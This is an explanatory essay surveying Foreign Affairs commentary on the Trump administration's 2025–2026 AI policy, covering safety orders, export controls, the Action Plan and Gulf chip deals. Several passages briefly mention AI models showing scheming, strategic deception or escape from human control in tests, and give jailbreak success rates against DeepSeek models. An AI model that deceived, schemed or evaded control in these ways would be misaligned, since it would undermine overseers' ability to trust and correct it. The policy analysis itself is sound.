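# Foreign Affairs essays on the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025

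## The four policy steps of 2025 and the essays that judged them

Between January and July 2025, the second Trump administration replaced much of the artificial intelligence (AI) policy it had inherited from Joe Biden. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January. Vice President J.D. Vance set out the new approach in a speech in Paris in February, the Commerce Department dropped a rule on AI chip exports in May, and the White House published a national strategy, the AI Action Plan, in July. Former officials and scholars wrote essays in Foreign Affairs on how these changes would affect AI safety and American competition with China.

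Foreign Affairs, founded in 1922, is the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Foreign Affairs (2026) calls itself the leading forum for debate on American foreign policy. It is written for officials, diplomats, academics and business people, so its contributors usually try to persuade those who make policy or advise on it.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

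Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order also covered visas, the labelling of synthetic images and the screening of DNA orders, but its main duties for AI developers are in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023). That section directed the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to demand information from any company building or planning to build a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model that could do well, perhaps after slight modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

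Companies had to report their training runs, who held the model weights (the numbers that encode a trained AI model and allow their holder to run it), and how they protected the runs and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, had written guidance for such tests, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

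The order provisionally separated these models from ordinary ones by compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of that. Owners of very large computing clusters, those capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

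Section 4.2 required disclosure, but it did not set a standard that models had to pass or make their release conditional on the government's consent. The order did point towards heavier regulation. Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and section 4.3 required agencies to work towards making safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure.

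Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including this one. It gives general reasons about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but none about AI.

Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the reasons three days later. It declared that US policy was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of the order that Trump had just revoked. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial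 Intelligence* (2025), was blunter, describing Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is hard to defend as a description of the reporting duties on developers, but it loosely fits the further regulation that Biden's order was preparing.

The revocation immediately removed the basis for the reporting duties, but the rest of Biden's order took longer to undo. Executive Order 14179 directed three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered "dominance". It also gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI, and required an action plan within 180 days.

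The AI Safety Institute, a Biden-era body in the Commerce Department that tests models together with their developers, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration later moved partway back toward Biden's approach. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI models, which the trade publication CIO Dive called "a striking about-face". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, although the oversight it sets up is voluntary.

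### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, the third large international meeting on AI. The first, in Britain in 2023, had been a "safety" summit, and Vance drew the contrast within the first minute: "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He said he would talk about AI opportunity.

The speech made four points. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States the partner of choice for countries adopting it. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and the administration would not let American AI become a tool of authoritarian censorship. Finally, AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them.

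Most of Vance's argument was about regulation. He said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already on top, and that the European Union's privacy law burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He also said that foreign governments thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies were making a terrible mistake. Clearly referring to China but not naming it, he warned against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

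Near the end of the speech, Vance told a story about holding Lafayette's sword, a weapon dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. He then conceded that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters," and returned to opportunity in the next sentence.

Vance's speech changed no law, but it mattered as a signal to other governments. So did his refusal to sign the summit's final statement, which Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters.

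### The AI diffusion rule

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. The United States had used them for some years to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended these controls to almost the whole world with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI diffusion rule.

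It sorted countries into three tiers. The first held the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, which could keep buying advanced chips with few restrictions. The third held countries under an American arms embargo, above all China, which remained effectively barred from buying them. All other countries were in the second tier, including Poland, a NATO ally. A second-tier country could import chips only up to a national ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced processors from 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count against the ceiling, and a country could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. Data-centre operators that met strict security conditions could also apply for much larger allowances of their own.

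The rule also extended export controls to AI model weights for the first time. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the official abstract from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. The control used the same threshold as Biden's executive order, 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models because requiring a licence for weights that anyone can already download would achieve little.

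The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, or with a few provisions until January 2026. On 13 May, two days before the main deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons for the rescission. The rule "would have stifled American innovation", imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Nobody could check the first two predictions, because the rule's main requirements had never applied. The third at least describes what the rule did. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, ordered enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a strategy of sharing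 American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

The same announcement tightened policy in other areas. It warned industry of the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including specific Huawei chips, and of the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. It also advised companies on how to keep chips from being diverted. A replacement rule was to follow.

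Commerce had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule but had not repealed it, so "rescission" overstates what it did. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule "remains legally in effect". Commerce itself told the auditors that it had only begun withdrawing the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The auditors concluded that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The diffusion rule's legal status made little difference to exporters, who could act as though it had gone.

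The diffusion rule seems to have formally ended in November 2026. A new chip regulation took effect on the 19th, and according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, the investment writer Michael Gayed (2026) identifies a Commerce rule with a similar five-country provision as the repeal. So the diffusion rule formally remained in place, but had no practical effect, throughout the period when the Foreign Affairs essays about 2025 were being written.

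### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House released the plan that Executive Order 14179 had commissioned. Its three pillars are accelerating innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. The plan lists its recommendations as unnumbered bullet points under about thirty headings, so counts of them vary. The White House put the total at more than 90.

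The innovation pillar starts with deregulation. Agencies are to look for federal rules that hinder AI, and to consider states' AI laws when awarding AI-related funding so that states with burdensome laws get less. NIST is to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. The plan encourages developers to publish open-weight models, partly so that the world builds on American ones. This pillar also contains some of the plan's safety content, which covers research into how AI systems work internally and how to control and evaluate them.

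The plan's infrastructure proposals mostly concern electricity and permits. They include faster environmental review for data centres and power plants, federal land to build them on, a stronger grid, more domestic chip factories, and training for electricians and other trades. The plan also calls for secure military data centres and a federal capacity to respond when AI systems fail or are attacked.

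Under the third pillar, Washington is to offer allies complete packages of American hardware, models and applications while enforcing chip controls more strictly, for instance by exploring features that reveal a chip's location. It is also to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt matching ones. CAISI is to evaluate frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, for national security risks, and to examine Chinese models as well. On biosecurity, the plan would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Biden's order had contained much the same idea.

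Most of this binds nobody until an agency acts on it. The three executive orders that Trump signed on the same day had more immediate force:

- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318) speeds up approval for large data centres and the power lines and plants that serve them. The legal database Counsel Stack records that it also revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed on 14 January 2025.
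- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* has the Commerce Department set up a programme to support the export packages.

The administration justifies the whole plan by the race with China. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military rewards. The plan avoids "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", as Vance had promised in Paris.

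### The essays and their authors

Several of the essayists had worked on the policies that Trump was undoing. According to the Podbean notes for a podcast about one of the essays, Ben Buchanan crafted the Biden administration's AI strategy. He and his former colleagues therefore had inside knowledge of the policies, but also an interest in concluding that their own work should be kept.

Buchanan has a commercial interest too. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) discloses that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, a leading American developer. The disclosure comes directly after an Anthropic estimate of how much new electricity American AI will need. The essay bases part of its case for government help with energy on that estimate, and Anthropic would benefit from the help. The estimate may still be right, but a reader should want a second source for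 it.

The main essays, in order of appearance:

- January 2025: Colin Kahl, *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*. Kahl was an under secretary of defense under Biden and, by the time of Pivotal States' *Peril and Promise in the U.S.–China AI Race* (2025), a podcast, directed Stanford's institute for international studies.
- Spring 2025: Michael Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb, *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*. Both held Pentagon posts under Biden, Horowitz on emerging military capabilities and Plumb as chief digital and AI officer.
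- Mid-2025: Kahl and Jim Mitre, *The Real AI Race*. Mitre works at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In their own summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they reject the picture of a single sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds top human experts across most mental tasks.
- November/December 2025: Buchanan and Tantum Collins, *The AI Grand Bargain*. Buchanan was Biden's special adviser for AI; Collins joined the staff of the National Security Council in 2023 and handled technology policy there until 2025.
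- January 2026: *The Myth of the AI Race*, on the Action Plan's idea of a contest with one winner. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation lists it among its publications.
- 2026: Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser.

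## Safety: what the essays say was lost, kept and left unplanned

### Expertise and testing inside the government

Buchanan and Collins give AI risk as their last reason for a closer partnership between Washington and the AI companies. They argue that some dangers, such as authoritarian states using AI to reshape the global order, would shrink if the United States stayed ahead, but that others would remain whichever country led. Several leading AI thinkers consider it plausible, or even likely, that a single malicious user could someday engineer a deadly new pathogen with a powerful model. Even with well-meaning users, a model might cause a catastrophic accident by doing something its makers never intended. Buchanan and Collins also list mass unemployment, an acute concentration of economic power, and discrimination by biased models in fields such as health care.

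They discuss the decisions that would follow, without estimating how likely any of this is. If one user could cause a catastrophe, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation of advanced systems, even if that slowed innovation. If AI took over a large share of human work, the government might have to pay for retraining on a huge scale or help restructure the economy. Officials would have to decide quickly about a technology that the government is not inventing and "about which it knows worryingly little".

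Buchanan and Collins stress the loss of people. The Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts, and by late 2025 many of them, including many of the top technical staff, had left or been fired by the new administration. The essay gives no figure for the departures. It also does not call for restoring the reporting duties of Executive Order 14110, even though Buchanan was Biden's AI adviser. Buchanan and Collins want the government to understand how reliably AI systems follow instructions, how they handle dangerous tasks, and whether they favour attack or defence.

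They find much of that still in place at CAISI, which featured prominently in the AI Action Plan. CAISI helped develop standardised tests, and AI companies often follow its guidance when testing their own models. Some companies have agreed to give it new systems before release. It also worked with the Department of Energy and Anthropic to test whether frontier models have dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. A company can hardly judge such a test alone, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Buchanan advises Anthropic, so he has an interest in praising this partnership, but CAISI's testing did continue. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory vetting, noted in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered models for testing before release since 2024 and that many other leading developers had just joined them.

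Trump had also left in force Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which contains safeguards against domestic surveillance and human rights abuses. According to Buchanan and Collins, Trump had done little to carry it out and had removed some of the senior career experts it depended on.

This evidence shows that federal safety work did not simply end in January 2025, but how much of it survived is harder to say. Kahl told the Pivotal States podcast in November 2025 that the Action Plan does not discuss AI safety but does discuss AI security near its end, including some of the same risks. *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, by Brandt, Duffy and colleagues, collects the views of seven Council on Foreign Relations experts. One of them, Sebastian Mallaby, writes that Biden had balanced three aims: staying ahead of China, spreading AI through the economy,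 and reducing risk. He argues that Trump was pursuing the first two at the expense of the third. His main evidence is the plan's support for open-weight models, which criminals and terrorists can download as easily as anyone else. But he concedes that Biden had avoided that problem too, so the example is weak evidence that Trump changed course.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote one of the Foreign Affairs essays, sees more continuity, counting the plan's biosecurity measures and its evaluations of frontier models as part of a bipartisan approach. He worries instead about money, because the plan names no funding for many of its tasks and the administration was cutting scientific research at the same time.

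### Planning for a crisis

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) starts with presidents who lost control of their agendas. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back in. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so that he could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take.

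Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, but they argue for planning because nobody knows how fast it will develop or exactly how it will change national security. A leader who expects little from AI could be wrong, and a crisis could arrive "this decade, if not during this presidential term". They want Washington to work out in advance which policy trade-offs and geopolitical shifts it might face, and to take practical steps now that reduce risk and strengthen American competitiveness. They say some measures that look infeasible or unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight.

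The reasoning is sound, but it would justify preparing for almost any serious threat. It works best for preparations that require little, such as a war game. A licensing law imposes a considerable burden even if the crisis never comes, so justifying one requires some idea of how likely the crisis is.

Kahl and Mitre describe five AI races with China, the last of which is a "race to the bottom" that they want both countries to avoid. Each side is tempted to cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind. The result could be misuse by rogue states or terrorists, unintended military escalation, or a superintelligent system that escapes human control. When they wrote, in mid-2025, experts at leading AI companies were warning that models would probably cross dangerous thresholds in biology and cyberattack within the year. Kahl and Mitre ask the government to run crisis simulations of catastrophic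 misuse and rogue AI, and to seek narrow cooperation with China, starting by sharing information about AI incidents and good safety practice.

In the podcast, Kahl ranked a catastrophic cyberattack first among the dangers, because AI coding tools already make good hackers faster and might let unskilled people do real damage. Kahl was also worried about engineered pathogens, and thought rogue AI could become a serious concern within about five years. Advanced models had already shown some scheming and deception in tests, but they were not yet capable or connected enough to do great harm by themselves.

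Kahl did not expect either country to slow down. Arms control inspectors can count bombers on a runway, but nobody knows how to verify limits on software that is used throughout the economy. At home, Kahl thought large regulatory frameworks were very unlikely under Trump and a Republican Congress, and said that an incident was the most likely reason for the government to slow AI development.

### Safety work with China

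Kahl and Mitre leave fairly open what cooperation with China would involve. In their April 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer supply much of the detail. They propose that the two governments share their methods for looking for dangers but not what they find.

Under this rule, Knight and Singer would let the two sides compare how to organise red teams, including the use of language models as testers, without revealing the specific tricks that make a model misbehave. The two sides could also discuss laboratory studies that measure whether AI help lets people of varying skill make dangerous compounds faster or more accurately than published literature does. Such studies can use harmless stand-ins, and the talks could cover the laboratory's security without discussing the methods for getting help from the model. Talks about safeguards could cover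 external tools such as content filters and usage restrictions, but not anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

Methods and findings are probably harder to separate than this suggests. Developers use red-team results to improve their models, so a better way of running red teams has some commercial and military value of its own. Still, the United States has reason to want safer Chinese models, because a terrorist anywhere could use an unsafe one. Knight and Singer cite US government research finding that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safety controls, drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American ones.

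The evidence that China is a serious partner for this is mixed. Its regulators have mostly cared about "content security", or keeping models from producing politically unwelcome text, but Knight and Singer see their focus widening. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several. A Chinese government framework published that September discusses weapons, self-replication and the misuse of open models. But Knight and Singer admit that China still lacks America's technical infrastructure for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks, and that it has discussed these risks more than it has made policy on them.

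The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, set a discouraging precedent. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who were more interested in chip controls. Kahl writes that China treated talking at all as a favour and wanted the export controls lifted in return. The Biden administration did get one result, an agreement with Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions.

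Knight and Singer propose bringing in experts close to government but outside it, from places such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, and letting Britain's AI Security Institute help when relations are bad. The following month, AI was on the agenda of the Trump–Xi summit. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, supported including it but rejected trading chips for safety promises. That position rules out the deal Beijing wanted in 2024 and leaves fear of extreme risks as China's main reason to cooperate.

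### The case against caution

Vance's defenders would answer that the essays cover the dangers of AI but not the harm from holding it back. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this case in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It calls Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and warns against following Europe, where it says layers of digital regulation, now including the EU's AI Act, have discouraged investment and left the continent without leading technology companies. It also sees excessive caution as a security risk, because if the West regulates its own companies into decline, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and privacy and free speech will suffer along with growth.

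The last step deserves a serious answer, because Buchanan and Collins also believe that losing to China would do great harm worldwide, but the evidence for the earlier steps is thin. Europe may lag for many reasons besides regulation, and R Street does not measure the burden that Executive Order 14110 placed on anyone. Kahl estimated in 2025 that China's best models had gone from being one or two years behind to being months behind. Part of that happened while the order was in force, but Kahl attributes it to Chinese talent, data and motivation. China's companies also narrowed the gap under a government that polices their models' output, so regulation as such does not seem to stop a country from competing.

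Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it does not bring even a durable technological lead. Kahl's estimate of a lead of a few months is consistent with this, and a lead that short gives little protection if a rival soon has a model with the same dangerous abilities.

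Vance's objection applies less to the essays' proposals than to Biden's order. Hiring experts, testing models by agreement, rehearsing a crisis and talking to Chinese scientists need not delay products. Only the sweeping regulation that Buchanan and Collins hold in reserve would delay them.

### When a test finds a dangerous capability

Jessica Brandt, another of the council's experts, pointed out as soon as the Action Plan appeared that it does not explain what happens when a model fails one of the government's voluntary evaluations. Major developers had promised to pause deployment if they lacked sufficient safeguards against a danger, but nobody had agreed what those safeguards should be or who would decide whether they were sufficient. Brandt warned that the problem could soon become urgent.

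The issue became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had breakthrough hacking abilities. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

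Unlike Biden's order, Trump's measures danger directly rather than by computing power, and it lets companies decide whether to cooperate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the new benchmark a firmer basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order. The benchmark is also much narrower, covering cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or the evasion of human control, which Biden's order included. Trump's order does not mention CAISI, the body that Buchanan and Collins wanted to strengthen, and it still does not say what the government will do about a model that crosses the threshold.

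Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration improvised a response by issuing an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says this followed a review of national security concerns.

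Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision entirely arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak had apparently prompted the decision, which rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether safety was the motive. The legal basis was also shaky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the AI diffusion rule was supposed to create the export control category for model weights. By dropping that rule, the administration gave up what might have been a clearer legal basis for its action against Anthropic.

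Chorev and Predd had warned of something close to this, with officials scrambling within the same presidential term over a danger that experts had described in advance. Kahl had identified the right danger and was also right that Congress would pass no broad framework. But the executive branch took control of releases without such a framework, and without a catastrophe prompting it to act.

The intervention soon reached beyond Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a programme is voluntary in name only once companies have seen what happens to a firm that displeases the government. It accepts that the action against Mythos may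 have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any check by Congress or the courts. The Foundation for American Innovation, a critic on the right, agrees about the effect, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June order a de facto involuntary system of prior approval.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters for Knight and Singer's plan because the British institute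 they want as a go-between has tested models jointly with the United States.

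## Chip exports: the diffusion rule, the Gulf deals and sales to China

Washington can restrict a finished model, as it briefly did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or it can restrict the chips a rival needs to build one. Chips are in some ways easier to restrict because they are physical goods, American companies (above all Nvidia) design the best ones, and China cannot make enough good ones itself. But Nvidia loses a sale for every chip Washington withholds, and the buyer may turn to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

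### The choice behind the repeal

The diffusion rule was a compromise between two aims, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explained when the rule appeared. Biden's officials wanted American companies to be able to sell to growing markets abroad, such as Southeast Asia, where governments were investing heavily in data centres full of Nvidia chips. But if AI was going to bring economic and military breakthroughs, they also wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control over the ability to build and run the most capable systems.

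A later Carnegie Endowment (2025) article on what should replace the rule warned against making controls too tight or too loose. Controls that are too tight would cut American companies off from major markets, probably slow AI development, and put the American lead at risk. Controls that are too loose may let buyers pass chips on to China, which officials call diversion, or let Chinese companies rent time on them over the internet. The article recommended keeping some version of the country tiers, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and cracking down harder on smuggling. It also recommended that Washington use access to chips as a bargaining tool with countries that might side with either the United States or China.

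Few people defended the rule exactly as Biden had left it. A commentator in the Washington Examiner complained that it turned every foreign shipment of advanced chips into a "Kafkaesque license chase". That was an exaggeration, since close allies and small orders faced few restrictions. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* agreed that the rule needed substantial changes, but called for a new framework covering both chips and model weights. The dispute was mostly about what should follow the repeal, and the administration had no replacement ready.

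Kahl had urged continuity in January 2025 in *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, subtitled "To Stay Ahead of China, Trump Must Build on Biden's Work". Kahl notes that a growing number of experts think AGI may arrive soon, with systems equivalent to millions of brilliant minds working at machine speed, and concludes that Washington has no time to lose in forming a global strategy.

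In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes how such beliefs led to chip controls. He writes that an influential group in Washington and Silicon Valley had come to believe that competition with China matters more than anything else, that AGI is close, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that America's big advantage is its control over the necessary chips. On those assumptions, lost exports hardly matter, because a country with AGI could use it to improve its AI and speed up research in many other fields, and would soon gain far more than Nvidia had given up. If AGI is far off, lost exports matter more, because the losses add up while China has years to develop its own chips.

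### Sacks's case for exports

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the main case for selling more chips abroad. On 13 May 2025 he told an investment forum in Riyadh that Biden's rule had "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world" (Economy Middle East carried the speech). Sacks considered this a mistake in principle because other countries will build AI data centres whatever Washington does, and whoever supplies the chips has a good chance of also supplying the software, cloud services and models. Programmers write for the hardware they have, he argued, so once a country has trained its engineers on American systems, switching is expensive. Early sales therefore lock in American standards for years.

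The same sales of Nvidia chips deny Huawei a market. If Washington blocks them, Huawei gains revenue to spend on better chips, foreign customers who help it improve its software, and a chance to set the standards itself.

Sacks also thought that critics exaggerated the danger of leaks. He said in Riyadh that "diffusion is not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all" and that there had been much misunderstanding about the diversion of chips. A National Security Council spokesman told Axios that leading the world in AI and keeping the best technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive" (*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, 2025). Sacks later called the decision to sell to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a turning point in making American technology dominant, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

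As Kahl and Mitre note in Foreign Affairs, Sacks justified the Gulf exports by the need "to win the AI race". Biden's officials had cited the same race to justify restricting chips. Sacks measures a lead by how many people and companies depend on American technology, while supporters of controls measure it by how much compute the rival lacks.

The newsletter ChinaTalk disputed the claim that Huawei could take over the Gulf market. It argued that China had an acute shortage of AI chips and no capacity to make more, so every chip sent to the Gulf would be one fewer for China's own AI developers. This was a strong objection in May 2025, but it gets weaker with every new Chinese chip factory. Sacks's point about lock-in holds up longer, because it depends on buyers' habits and doesn't assume that Huawei could replace Nvidia immediately.

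### The Gulf deals

Trump took this approach to the Gulf in the same week. Daniel Benaim made the case for the resulting deals in *Compute Is the New Oil*, published in Foreign Affairs in December 2025. He writes that Gulf states could overtake Europe and India in AI infrastructure and eventually become the third-largest centre of computing power, after the United States and China. They have money, abundant energy and now access to chips.

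Benaim thinks the Gulf deals could benefit the United States in several ways if Washington handles them well. Gulf wealth would flow into American AI companies, which could also build in places with few of the power shortages and permit delays they face at home. From the Gulf, American hardware and software could reach billions of users in Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. The United States might also displace China as the region's top technology partner.

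Buchanan and Collins see the same abundant energy as a danger. They argue that if the United States does not build more power plants, its companies will feel pressure to move critical AI facilities to oil-rich regions such as the Gulf, where an autocratic host unhappy with American behaviour could "punish Washington with the flick of a switch". They compare this to the offshoring of chip manufacturing, which left the United States dependent on foreign suppliers. They want the United States to build at home, so they would see some of the benefits Benaim describes as signs that American energy policy had failed.

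*If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that such a switch would be weaker than an oil embargo, because no single country controls the supply of compute. CSIS sees a limited and conditional potential for disruption. It also worries that governments could use chips meant for civilian purposes to start military programmes or strengthen authoritarian rule. Buchanan and Collins's warning is most convincing for military uses and the training of frontier models, where even a short interruption could do serious damage, and less convincing for a chatbot service that a company could move to another data centre.

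The deals also carried risks of diversion and remote access, which dominated the early debate, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. The administration gave outsiders little information for judging these risks. When Trump announced the deals, Axios could not establish whether they would restrict who could use the chips or for what purpose, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* questioned whether the administration had decided on crucial terms. After the AI Action Plan was published, *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, still found significant gaps in governance and oversight.

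The Council on Foreign Relations thought the Gulf deals announced in May 2025 might bring more than a million advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The US and UAE governments planned an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of electricity. It would include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the state-backed company G42 is building with American partners.

Licences followed slowly and covered far fewer chips. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that on 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a Saudi government-backed company. Even if each company could buy the full amount, the total would be 70,000 chips, or 7 percent of a million. Humain had said earlier that day that it wanted 600,000.

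The diffusion rule set a ceiling of roughly 50,000 processors per country, or double that with a security agreement. That might not have prevented a first batch of this size, though officials based the ceiling on chips much less powerful than the GB300. The million chips would have far exceeded it. So the repeal affected what the Gulf states could plan more than what they had received by the end of 2025.

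The administration went much further in July 2026, little more than a year after the proposed ceiling on the UAE's chip imports. The UAE government and approved companies can now import advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, and American firms that operate in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. The UAE also became the first Arab state with the trusted export status known as A:5 (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*).

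The reasons Freifeld reports have little to do with whether chips might leak. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and its trade with and investment in the United States. The new rule also commits the department to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify about the rule. The investment is a good reason to want the security case made public, though it does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment.

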